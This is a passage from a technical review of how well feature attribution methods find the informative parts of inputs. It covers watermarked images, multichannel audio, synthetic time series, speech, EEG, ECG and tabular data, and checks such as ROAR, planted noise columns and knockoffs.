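Images are usually encoded with 0 as the darkest value and 1 as the brightest. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reversed this encoding and repeated the experiment with newly trained networks. The images contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but several methods now gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it.

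The formulas for value-multiplied methods explain why. The logo raises a fairly dark pixel's value from 0.3 to about 0.8. This moves it further from a baseline of zero, so its score would grow if the slope stayed the same. With the encoding reversed, the same pixel goes from 0.7 to about 0.2, so its score would shrink. Reversing the encoding has the same effect as changing the baseline from black to white.

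The result reversed for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε in all three kinds of network, and for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more attribution, much as an edge filter does. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, which fits this explanation.

Distance from the baseline is therefore a better description than "visual salience" of what drives the methods that reversed. "Visual salience" is misleading because a watermark is equally conspicuous to a viewer whichever way the computer stores its brightness. The researchers conclude that raw intensity mattered more than edges. Brightness alone could account for a relative importance of about 1.4, so the rest of the 1.72 for integrated gradients on balanced networks would have to come from steeper slopes on the watermark.

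The study used each method's default settings and did not test plain saliency, so its results are weak evidence about saliency or about integrated gradients with a less extreme baseline, such as the average image.

### Changing the lightness of whole images

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

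The confounded networks relied heavily on lightness. Their ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, a much larger drop than in the watermark experiment. Darkness was evidence for an animal and brightness for a vehicle, so an explanation based on informativeness should give the lightness channel a high score in both cases.

Four of the five methods instead gave lightness more attribution in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of which data the network had trained on. The value-multiplied formula again predicts this pattern. Average lightness was 1/3 in darkened images, 1/2 in unaltered ones and 2/3 in brightened ones, so with equal slopes the average scores would be in the ratio 2:3:4.

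Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores for lightness did not differ noticeably between dark and bright images in the balanced and clean networks. In the confounded networks, it gave slightly more attribution to lightness in both dark and bright images than in unaltered ones, as expected if attribution reflects how informative a feature is. The conclusion that attribution is largely independent of the model is therefore too broad even for the five methods in this study.

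### False alarms and missed cues

The watermark result agrees with an earlier warning from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

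They also tested directly whether a network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the cue's class. They treated the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, to compare each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the cue. Unrelated images score close to zero. By their rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows their results for the hospital tag.

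| Images | Saliency, network relies on tag | Saliency, normal network | Integrated gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated gradients, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, saliency matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not rely on it, so a person who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network relied on it.

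The methods also seemed to miss the blurred background. In networks that relied on the blur, the similarity between the methods' maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all four methods and three tasks. This evidence is less reliable than the evidence for false alarms, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. For a network that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible cues. The maps made participants somewhat more doubtful, but they did not clearly reject the network. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about possible cues and used TCAV, which measures a class's sensitivity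 to a concept the user supplies.

### Does a new watermark change the output?

Attribution to a watermark is a false alarm only if the watermark has little effect on the network. The watermark study has no direct equivalent of the switching test, but its ROC-AUC values give some evidence of the watermark's effect. Adding a watermark to half the test photographs lowered the clean networks' ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.85. ROC-AUC depends only on how the outputs rank the images, so the watermark must have changed some outputs. High attribution to it was therefore at least partly correct for those networks.

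The values also allow a rough estimate of the effect, if each class's scores follow a bell curve and every watermark shifts the score by the same amount. On these assumptions, the shift would be about 1.1 times the average gap between a dog's score and a cat's in the confounded networks, three quarters of the gap in the clean ones and a third in the balanced ones. (This is an original calculation from the ROC-AUC table.)

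The balanced networks responded least to the watermark, and the methods gave it the least attribution there. But the confounded networks probably responded to it more strongly than the clean ones did, while every method gave it more attribution in the clean networks. Attribution therefore followed the watermark's effect on the output only loosely. Comparing each network's outputs for the same photograph with and without the watermark would show how much of the attribution was justified.

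### What absolute values hide

Like noise mass, relative importance sums the absolute values of the scores, so contributions that cancel in the output still count. If a network learned to subtract some of the watermark's pixels from others, the watermark would look important even though it barely changed the output.

Keeping the signs of the scores could separate the networks better. The watermark should push the output towards "dog" in a confounded network, while its pushes should roughly cancel in a balanced one. For integrated gradients, one could add up the signed scores in the watermarked area and compare the total with that for the same photograph without the watermark. The study doesn't report this comparison. It shows that the size of the scores is a poor guide to the shortcut, but their signs might still reveal it. The warning still applies to the many heat maps that show only the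 size of the scores.

### How strong was the confounding?

In the confounded training data, a watermarked image was four times as likely to show a dog as a cat. The watermark was a useful clue, but the networks could separate the animals well without it. The clean networks reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 on clean images, and the confounded networks reached only 0.92 with the watermark. A stronger shortcut might have left a clearer trace in the attributions.

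In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assigned labels to bird photographs at random and then altered only the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network could then beat chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct attribution map for these networks should place nearly all its attribution on the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image.

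They also varied how informative the rest of the photograph was by keeping 50% to 100% of the original labels. As the birds became more informative, SHAP gave the watermark less attribution, as it should. Saliency followed the expected range only in images that had the watermark, and the other kinds of alteration showed no such trend. So some methods respond to informativeness, at least for watermarks and over a wide enough range.

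The same experiments suggest that visibility affects attribution. SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in a larger font, even though the labels made every watermark equally informative. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues point out that favoring visible cues is the opposite of what an auditor needs, since auditors most need help with cues that are hard to see.

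Averaging over a whole dataset can make a strong shortcut easier to detect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied networks that could use a person's sex as a shortcut when predicting hair colour or disease. They used Grad-CAM's coarse maps to rank the regions of each image by attribution. They then measured how closely the network's ranking matched that of a second network trained to predict sex, controlling for the ranking of a third network trained on balanced data.

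When 99.5% of the training images followed the shortcut, these partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 for faces and chest X-rays. As the share of exceptions rose from 10% to 40%, they fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. The watermark study had 20% exceptions, well above the share at which the correlations were strongest. Achara and colleagues also needed to know which attribute to test and to have a balanced network for comparison, so their success doesn't show that an attribution map alone can reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

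*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a related technique to trace a prediction back to features of the training images. As an artificial patch became more common in the training data, a larger share of the highest-scored pixels fell on it. This again suggests that the strength of the shortcut matters, although the method differs from those in the watermark study.

Weak confounding can't explain all the negative results, because the lightness networks relied heavily on their shortcut and four of the five methods still followed brightness. *Feature salience* seems to have no published reply or independent replication. A replication could raise the share of dog images with watermarks in steps from 50% to 100%, record how much each watermark changes the output, and keep the signs of the attribution scores. Adding saliency and a second baseline would show how much of the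 result comes from multiplying by pixel values.

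## Audio and time-series tests

In a recording with several channels, the signal may be in only one of them and may last for only part of the time, with noise everywhere else. The audio part of ChaosMining (June 2024) tests whether attribution methods identify the right channel. Each clip lasts one second and has ten channels. The first contains someone saying one of 35 words, such as "left" or "seven", and the other nine contain either Gaussian noise or animal sounds from a rainforest. At 16,000 samples per second, 144,000 of a clip's 160,000 input values have nothing to do with the word.

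Shi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on about 85,000 clips for each type of noise, and kept about 10,000 more for validation. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a clip step by step and carries a memory forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with gates that control what the memory keeps. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the clip, and a transformer relates each moment to all the others.

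### The share of attribution on the speech channel

The paper labels its audio score "FPrec", its name for precision at k. But the formula in the text adds up the absolute attribution on the speech channel and divides it by the total for all ten channels:

share = Σₜ |a₁,ₜ| / Σ_c Σₜ |a_c,ₜ|

Here c is the channel and t is the time step. The result equals one minus the noise mass, and attribution spread evenly over the clip would score 0.1. If the table actually contains precision at 1, random scores would also get 0.1, so the comparison with chance is valid for either metric.

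| Network | Noise | Accuracy | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | Gaussian | 67.0% | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.275 | 0.447 |
| RNN | rainforest | 63.2% | 0.644 | 0.541 | 0.340 | 0.482 |
| LSTM | Gaussian | 73.8% | 0.684 | 0.590 | 0.260 | 0.515 |
| LSTM | rainforest | 76.1% | 0.810 | 0.772 | 0.439 | 0.546 |
| TCN | Gaussian | 81.0% | 0.641 | 0.297 | 0.258 | 0.539 |
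| TCN | rainforest | 82.5% | 0.721 | 0.427 | 0.337 | 0.561 |
| Transformer | Gaussian | 23.3% | 0.460 | 0.236 | 0.138 | 0.335 |
| Transformer | rainforest | 25.8% | 0.513 | 0.315 | 0.193 | 0.373 |

Saliency had the highest share in all eight rows and integrated gradients had the lowest. On the LSTM with rainforest noise, saliency had a share of 0.810, which means that the speech channel received 38 times as much attribution as the average noise channel. Integrated gradients had a share of 0.439, or seven times as much attribution as the average noise channel. Integrated gradients would therefore usually identify the speech channel, but it placed more than half of its attribution on the noise channels.

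The speech channel's share of attribution did not always rise with accuracy. The TCN recognised the most words, but saliency and DeepLIFT gave the speech channel a larger share on the LSTM than on the TCN. The transformer recognised only about a quarter of the words, far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing, but its speech channel still received almost eight times as much saliency as the average channel of Gaussian noise.

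Shi and colleagues report that networks and attribution methods both did better with rainforest sounds than with Gaussian noise, as they had with flower photographs. This is true for three of the networks, but the RNN was less accurate with rainforest sounds. Its shares for saliency and DeepLIFT also fell slightly, though by less than they varied between training runs.

### Why integrated gradients did badly

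Shi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weakness of integrated gradients. The method uses a baseline of zero, which in audio means silence, and the straight path from that baseline to the clip may pass through inputs unlike any real data.

The silent baseline can't fully explain the weak results of integrated gradients, because DeepLIFT and feature ablation also compare each clip with silence. DeepLIFT nearly matched saliency on the LSTM with rainforest noise. It was nearly as weak as integrated gradients only on the TCN with Gaussian noise, so the baseline may matter more for that network.

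A baseline of silence puts the speech channel at a disadvantage, because value-multiplied scores grow with a sample's distance from zero. The researchers scaled every channel to lie between −1 and 1. The largest of 16,000 Gaussian samples is about four standard deviations from zero, so by this report's own calculation, the average noise sample is about 0.2 from zero after scaling. A spoken word reaches its peak only briefly and usually leaves part of the one-second clip almost silent, so with equal slopes, the noise channels would tend to score higher than the speech channel.

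Every point on the straight line between silence and a clip is the same clip at a lower volume. But the networks were trained on channels that all had the same range, so they may respond unpredictably to a clip at a tenth of its normal volume.

The ten-step approximation is a third possible cause, as it was for images. A large gap between the total score and the change in output would show that ten steps were too few. The paper doesn't report this gap or test another baseline, so its results can't separate the three causes.

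### Speech in a random channel

Shi and colleagues also made clips with the speech in a randomly chosen channel. They dropped this condition because none of the four networks learned to recognise the words, so there was nothing for an attribution method to find.

The structure of the networks probably explains this failure. In an image, convolutional filters slide across height and width, so they can detect a small photograph anywhere. In these audio networks, the first layer slides only along time and merges the ten channels using fixed weights. The layer can give the other channels small weights when the speech is always in channel 1, but if the speech moves between channels, any fixed weights that let it through also let noise through. The audio results therefore apply to recordings in which the same sensor always carries the signal.

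The score also gives little information about timing because it counts all attribution on the speech channel as correct, including any on the silence before the word.

### Noise at 20, 15 and 10 decibels

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé et al. (2023) designed a synthetic dataset with known discriminative features. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) adapts it to test the effect of noise. Each example has four slow sine waves of 500 time steps, plus two faster bursts of 100 steps at random places, with frequencies between 10 and 50. The class depends on whether the two burst frequencies add up to more than 60, so a network usually needs both bursts. The slow waves don't affect the class.

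The researchers then add Gaussian noise at three signal-to-noise ratios, which they express in decibels (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. At 15 dB it has about 32 times the power, and at 10 dB it has ten times. A network can also combine evidence from all 100 steps of a burst. At 10 dB, the burst's total energy is 1,000 times the noise variance of a single step, which makes it easy to detect.

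The study trained a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the series forwards and backwards) and a transformer. It compared six attribution methods by replacing the highest-scored time steps with random values and measuring how far the network's output for its predicted class fell. A larger fall means the method better identified the steps the network relied on. The table gives the area under the curve of this fall, rescaled so that the best of the six methods gets 1 and the worst 0.

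| Method | Convolutional network | Bidirectional LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shapley sampling was the best method on average for all three networks, and Kernel SHAP was always last. On a second measure, which also rewards low scores for steps that the network doesn't need, Deep SHAP beat Shapley sampling for the convolutional network, 1.00 to 0.74. Shapley sampling also takes a lot of computation, because scoring the 2,000 values individually requires about 2,000 runs of the network for each order in which the method adds them.

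These figures don't measure how much the noise reduced the methods' effectiveness. Each one averages the results for clean data and all three noise levels, and the rescaling removes any decline that the methods share. If every method became half as effective at 10 dB, the table would look the same. Shapley sampling kept its lead as the noise changed, since its rescaled scores varied little between the four conditions. Deep SHAP's rescaled scores on the transformer varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

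In ChaosMining, DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients on the LSTM by a wide margin, but here integrated gradients scored 0.72 and DeepLIFT 0.31. Integrated gradients is therefore not generally the weaker method for recurrent networks. Replacing the highest-scored steps tests the ranking, whereas ChaosMining's formula tests the total. The study did not include saliency, so it doesn't show whether saliency would still lead in a test of this kind.

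Averages also hide failures on individual examples. When the researchers replaced the 15% of steps that Deep SHAP scored highest, the transformer's output fell by an average of 66%. In two of the four examples they show from this test, the highest scores clustered on a fast burst and the output fell sharply. In the other two, the scores were scattered over the whole series and the output barely changed. A small fall does not always mean the method failed, because replacing important steps can also have less effect on an example far from the decision boundary.

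The researchers know where they placed the bursts but don't report how much attribution the bursts received. Their test therefore checks the scores against the network's behaviour, not against the informative part of the data.

### Speech: agreement between retrained networks

Recordings of real speech don't come with a list of the time steps an explanation should highlight, but researchers can still test whether the explanation stays the same when they retrain the network. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues did this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025). They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech transformer pretrained on unlabelled recordings, nine times per task with different random seeds. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, to identify which of 40 people was speaking, and to classify the action, object and location in a spoken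 command. The networks were at least 99% accurate on every task.

For each recording, the researchers took the 20% of positions with the highest scores in one network and measured what share of them was also in the top 20% for another. Random scores would agree on 0.2. They compared saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation on three types of input:

- the raw waveform
- a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time
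- the output of wav2vec2's first convolutional layers, which the researchers kept fixed during fine-tuning

At the finest time resolution, agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent method, with a median of about 0.7 on the gender task when it scored the convolutional output. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input.

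Shen and colleagues expected summing the scores over longer stretches to smooth out small differences. They tried 20-millisecond frames and whole words, but the general pattern didn't change, and agreement on the command tasks still never passed 0.6, possibly because they kept the signs of the scores when summing. Large positive and negative scores within a word can cancel, leaving a small remainder that varies from network to network. ChaosMining's formula avoids this by taking absolute values first.

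Agreement was much higher on the command tasks when LIME and feature ablation altered whole words from the start. Removing the word "lights" from a command removes the evidence for the object, whichever network is used. The type of input also mattered less at this resolution. Agreement didn't improve for gender or speaker identity, where the clues are spread over the whole recording and no single word is essential.

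Low agreement doesn't prove the explanations were wrong. Two networks can recognise the same voice from different vowels, and correct explanations would then disagree. Shen and colleagues assume that networks with the same starting point and nearly identical predictions use similar features, which is reasonable but hard to verify.

High agreement is also weak evidence, especially for integrated gradients. Its scores depend partly on each sample's distance from silence, which is the same for all nine networks. A map of loudness alone would get a perfect agreement of 1 without using any network. This may be why integrated gradients was the most consistent method here and the worst at finding the speech channel in ChaosMining. Comparing the results with a loudness map, as well as with shuffled scores, would show how much of the agreement comes from the recording.

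### EEG: resemblance to the average brain response

EEG researchers have some idea of what a network should find, because the average brain response to a picture or sound has a known timing and location. Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, compared attribution maps with that response. They used two tasks to train EEGNet, a small convolutional network designed for EEG, and ResNet18, a deeper one designed for images.

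| Task | People | Trials | Chance | Logistic regression | EEGNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three pictures a person saw | 26 | 6,066 | 33% | 44% | 52% | 53% |
| Whether a segment came before or after a tone | 20 | 16,000 | 50% | 59% | 69% | 63% |

The networks were tested on people whose recordings were not in the training data. These accuracies are modest, as expected given the low amplitude of EEG responses.

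For each person, the researchers correlated the attribution map with the size of the EEG response at every moment and recorded the highest correlation. They tested saliency and Grad-CAM, which they applied to early, middle and late layers of each network.

| Task and network | Saliency | Grad-CAM, early layer | Grad-CAM, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, EEGNet | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Pictures, ResNet18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
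| Tone, EEGNet | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Tone, ResNet18 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

These numbers are inflated, because the highest of many correlations is above zero even for random maps. The picture task has 208 electrodes and 192 moments. If all of these were independent, a random map's highest correlation would be about 0.2, by this report's calculation. Neighbouring electrodes record similar activity, which would probably raise that figure. Saliency's correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 may therefore be only slightly better than chance.

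Grad-CAM's lead is also hard to interpret. A map that simply copied the EEG signal would get a perfect correlation, and an early layer's output still looks much like its input. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity partly explains the result. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a map wrong, because a network may use real patterns that disappear when researchers average many trials.

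The timing of the attributions was more convincing. Both networks' highest scores fell mostly within 0.3 seconds of a picture and 0.2 seconds of a tone, when the brain's known responses occur. The locations were less consistent. On the picture task, EEGNet's attributions were strongest at the back of the head, where visual responses are strong, but ResNet18's included central and frontal electrodes. The researchers consider EEGNet's features more relevant to neuroscience, but the frontal electrodes could be suppressors that helped ResNet18's predictions.

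Saliency also produced a response-like pattern in segments recorded before the tone, when there was no response. Grad-CAM's maps of those segments were faint and diffuse. Saliency's pattern arises because the method measures a slope, or how much the network's output changes with a small change in each input. To classify a segment as "before" the tone, a network has to use the times and electrodes where a response would appear, so a change there would alter its output. If the two class probabilities add up to 1, the slopes for "before" and "after" also have the same size. A saliency map can therefore show which times and electrodes a network uses to detect a response, but not whether a response is present.

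### ECG: measuring the noise in an explanation

Doctors complain that explanations of medical recordings highlight too much. Kelly and Blake (2026), in *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy*, try to measure this excess without knowing which parts of a recording should be highlighted. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 17 classes of heart rhythm from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and explained its predictions for 1,000 ECGs of 3,600 time steps each.

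They treat each explanation as if it were a signal and split it into frequencies. If pᵢ is the share of the explanation's power at frequency i, then

spectral entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy, measured in bits, is low for a smooth explanation because most of its power is at a few low frequencies. It is higher for random scores, which spread their power over all frequencies. By this report's calculation, white noise over 3,600 time steps would have an entropy of about 10.2 bits.

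| Tool | Average entropy (bits) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| ReX | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 9.04 | 0.39 |
| Gradient SHAP | 9.16 | 0.33 |
| LIME (time-series version) | 10.20 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 10.21 | 0.04 |

Kernel SHAP's explanations were indistinguishable from white noise by this measure, consistent with its last place in the decibel test. Sampling error may be the cause, since Kelly and Blake used every tool's default settings and did not test whether more samples would help.

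The paper's results for LIME are inconsistent. Its table gives an average entropy of 10.20 bits with almost no variation, but an example plot shows 3.73 bits and the text describes LIME's entropy as relatively low. At least one of these must be a mistake, so the LIME result is best disregarded.

Low entropy doesn't mean that an explanation is right. In an ECG with a premature ventricular contraction, an early extra heartbeat, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP had high entropy, but their highest peaks were in the correct region. Grad-CAM had the lowest entropy but marked only the general area. Its output is smooth because it produces only six values for this network and stretches them over 3,600 time steps. ReX, which Kelly helped to develop, gave the correct region the most weight and also had low entropy.

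Kelly and Blake accept that spectral entropy can't measure accuracy, but they argue that it captures how concentrated an explanation is. This is true only of broad, smooth peaks. A spike at a single time step contains all frequencies equally, so an explanation that marked only one correct step would have an entropy of 10.8 bits and count as noisier than white noise. Spectral entropy therefore measures smoothness, and it would penalise a precise explanation of a very brief event.

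The measure also does not show where the roughness comes from. Kelly and Blake attribute it to the tools, because each tool except ReX had similar entropy across all 17 classes. But the tools all explained the same network, and its jagged slopes could also produce that consistency. Running the tools on a simple model with known, smooth weights would separate the two causes, since any roughness would then have to come from the tool or the recording.

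## Checking attributions on real data, where the predictive features are unknown

In 2016 Santander, a Spanish bank, released data on its customers through Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The table has 369 unnamed features and one target, whether the customer was dissatisfied. Because the predictive features are unknown, Shi and colleagues could not score the attributions directly. They used the attributions to select features, then measured how well a model could predict the target from those features.

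### Eliminating features round by round

About 96% of the customers were satisfied. Shi and colleagues discarded satisfied customers at random until the two classes were equal, which left 6,016 rows, and held back a fifth of these for validation. They then repeated three steps:

1. Train a network on the current features.
2. Score each feature on the validation rows with an attribution method.
3. Drop the half of the features with the lowest scores.

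The procedure reduces 369 features to three in seven rounds. It adapts recursive feature elimination, which normally ranks features by the coefficients of a simple model. For comparison, the researchers also ran the ordinary version with logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a decision tree.

When each model predicted from the features it had selected, the networks that used feature ablation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT consistently beat the three simpler models. Saliency is not among these methods, although it ranked features best in the synthetic tables. This may be because saliency needs standardised columns, whereas Shi and colleagues scaled every column to between 0 and 1.

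Networks might also score higher because they predict better from any set of features, so the researchers trained networks on the features that the simpler models had selected. The networks still predicted better from the attribution-based selections than from those of logistic regression and the SVM. But the decision tree's selections were about as good as the attribution-based ones, and better when only a few features remained. The paper's claim that attribution selects more predictive features than ordinary elimination therefore holds in comparison with the linear models but not with the tree.

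The paper shows these results only as curves. With about 1,200 validation rows, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so small gaps between curves could be due to chance.

Elimination with networks is also slow, because every round trains a new network. Shi and colleagues tested it on five of their synthetic formulas and found that it had lower prediction error and higher precision than the simpler models but took much longer, even with a graphics processor. They recommend it for small datasets, or where better performance justifies the longer run time.

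Good accuracy with a few features shows that those features are sufficient, but not that the others are noise, because a dropped column may duplicate one that stayed. The procedure also never reconsiders a dropped column, and it drops the most columns in the first round, when the network has only 13 training rows per column. Eliminating features at random would show how much the attributions contributed, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

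### Removing the top features and retraining

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the highest-scored features, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The new model is trained on the altered inputs, whereas simpler deletion tests use a model that was not trained on such inputs.

Katakam applied ROAR to two public tables in 2026. Adult has 104 columns about 45,222 people and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Credit has 23 columns about 30,000 credit card customers and is used to predict who will default. Katakam ranked the columns by each method's average absolute score over the training rows, replaced the values in the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of columns with the column's mean, and retrained the network each time.

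His score is the area under the accuracy curve from 0% to 50% removal, and a lower score is better. The last two columns of the table, calculated for this report, convert the areas into the average fall in accuracy from starting values of 81.5% on Adult and 77.4% on Credit.

| Method | Area, Adult | Area, Credit | Average fall, Adult | Average fall, Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
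| Input times gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, because the areas differ by less than 0.01. But the areas are close partly because most of each one is accuracy that a model could reach without any features. Always predicting the more common class would be right about 75% of the time on Adult and 78% on Credit. Measured by the average fall in accuracy, integrated gradients did almost twice as well as AGOP-IxG on Adult, and LIME did more than three times as well as input times gradient on Credit. However, the order of the methods changed between Adult and Credit, so the results don't support choosing any one of them.

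The Credit result has a more basic problem, because even with every feature, the network was slightly less accurate than always predicting that the customer will pay. Accuracy fell further when the networks were retrained with fewer features. Lost information can't explain this, since always predicting payment would still be 78% accurate, so the falls must partly reflect overfitting. ROC-AUC would have been a better measure than accuracy for a table with so few defaults.

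On Adult, accuracy rose to about 82% after the top 5% to 10% of columns were removed, for every method except LIME. Katakam explains this by redundancy, which is ROAR's main weakness. Adult has one column for being married and another for being a husband, and a model that loses the first can use the second. A correct ranking then looks wrong because removing an important column doesn't lower accuracy. Katakam doesn't report results for a random ranking, so it isn't clear how much accuracy would have fallen if columns had been removed at random.

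ROAR also evaluates an average over many rows, so an applicant can't use it to check whether one explanation is right. Since every step trains a new model, it tests what the data contain more than what the original model used. Katakam's test took 200 training runs and about seven hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Planting noise columns

When the noise features in a dataset are unknown, an analyst can add columns of noise and retrain the model. The attributions these columns receive show how high a feature can score without carrying information. Real features that score no higher can't be distinguished from noise by their attributions.

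The number of planted columns determines how strict the test is. Suppose the analyst accepts a real feature only if it outscores all m planted columns. A noise feature that behaves like a planted column then passes with probability 1/(m + 1), because each of the m + 1 columns is equally likely to score highest.

The table applies this to 1,000 rows and 100 real columns, 90 of which are noise. The columns are independent and standardised. The model is a linear regression whose errors have standard deviation 1, and the score is saliency. All the figures are calculated, and the last column is approximate.

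| Planted columns | Typical threshold | Chance that a given noise column passes | Noise columns expected to pass | Chance that any noise column passes | Chance that a column with a true weight of 0.15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50% | 45 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0.06 | 10% | 9 | 91% | 99% |
| 19 | 0.07 | 5% | 4.5 | 83% | 98% |
| 99 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.9 | 48% | 92% |
| 1,710 | 0.12 | 0.06% | 0.05 | 5% | 74% |

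The easiest version of the test, with a single planted column, is nearly useless. With as many planted columns as original ones, about one noise column passes on average, which is good enough for most screening. Keeping the chance that any noise column passes to 5% requires 19 planted columns for every noise column, which could mean 7,011 planted columns for Santander's 369 features.

Adding all 1,710 noise columns at once would give the example more columns than rows, so least squares would have no unique solution. The analyst can instead plant 18 batches of 95, retrain for each batch and pool the planted scores. It takes less computation to plant only 50 columns, estimate the standard deviation of their weights (to within about 10%) and set the threshold at 3.5 standard deviations, which again comes to about 0.12. This assumes that noise scores follow a bell curve, but a network's noise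 scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

Planted noise columns should resemble the real ones. Gaussian columns are a poor match for a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 2% of customers. Shuffled copies of the real columns are better, because each copy keeps its original's distribution but loses any link to the target.

Shuffling also breaks the correlations between columns, so a real column with no effect of its own may score above every shuffled copy because it is correlated with a predictive column. The test can also miss predictive features. If the network has failed to learn a pattern, as happened with XOR pairs among 128 or more features, the predictive features will score no higher than the shuffled copies.

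### Knockoff copies

Knockoffs, which the statisticians Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, deal with correlated columns. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the target. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, so swapping a feature with its copy leaves the distribution of the table unchanged. The analyst trains one model on originals and copies together and computes, for each feature j,

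Wⱼ = average |score of feature j| − average |score of its copy|

For a noise feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many noise features are among the large positive ones. To keep the expected share of noise in the selection below q, the analyst selects features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive value that satisfies

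(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, the rule can select 20 features only if at most one feature is at or below −t. It can't select fewer than ten features at this level, so it could never select an XOR pair alone.

"Noise" here has the narrower meaning of a feature that adds no information once the other features are known. A suppressor variable adds information, so it isn't noise by this definition. Two identical columns are both noise, because each adds nothing once the other is known. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the features are distributed, which is hard to get for a table with hundreds of columns.

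### Randomising the weights or the labels

Another check is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones, or shuffle the labels and retrain, and see whether the explanations change. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned from the data. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), summarise the best-known use of these tests, a 2018 study by Adebayo and others. In that study, many popular methods gave maps that didn't depend on a network's higher layers or on whether its training labels were real. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best on these tests.

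Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weak evidence for it, because a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass. Comparing attribution maps with an edge filter's output, as in the tests with correlated noise, also detects explanations that depend little on the model.

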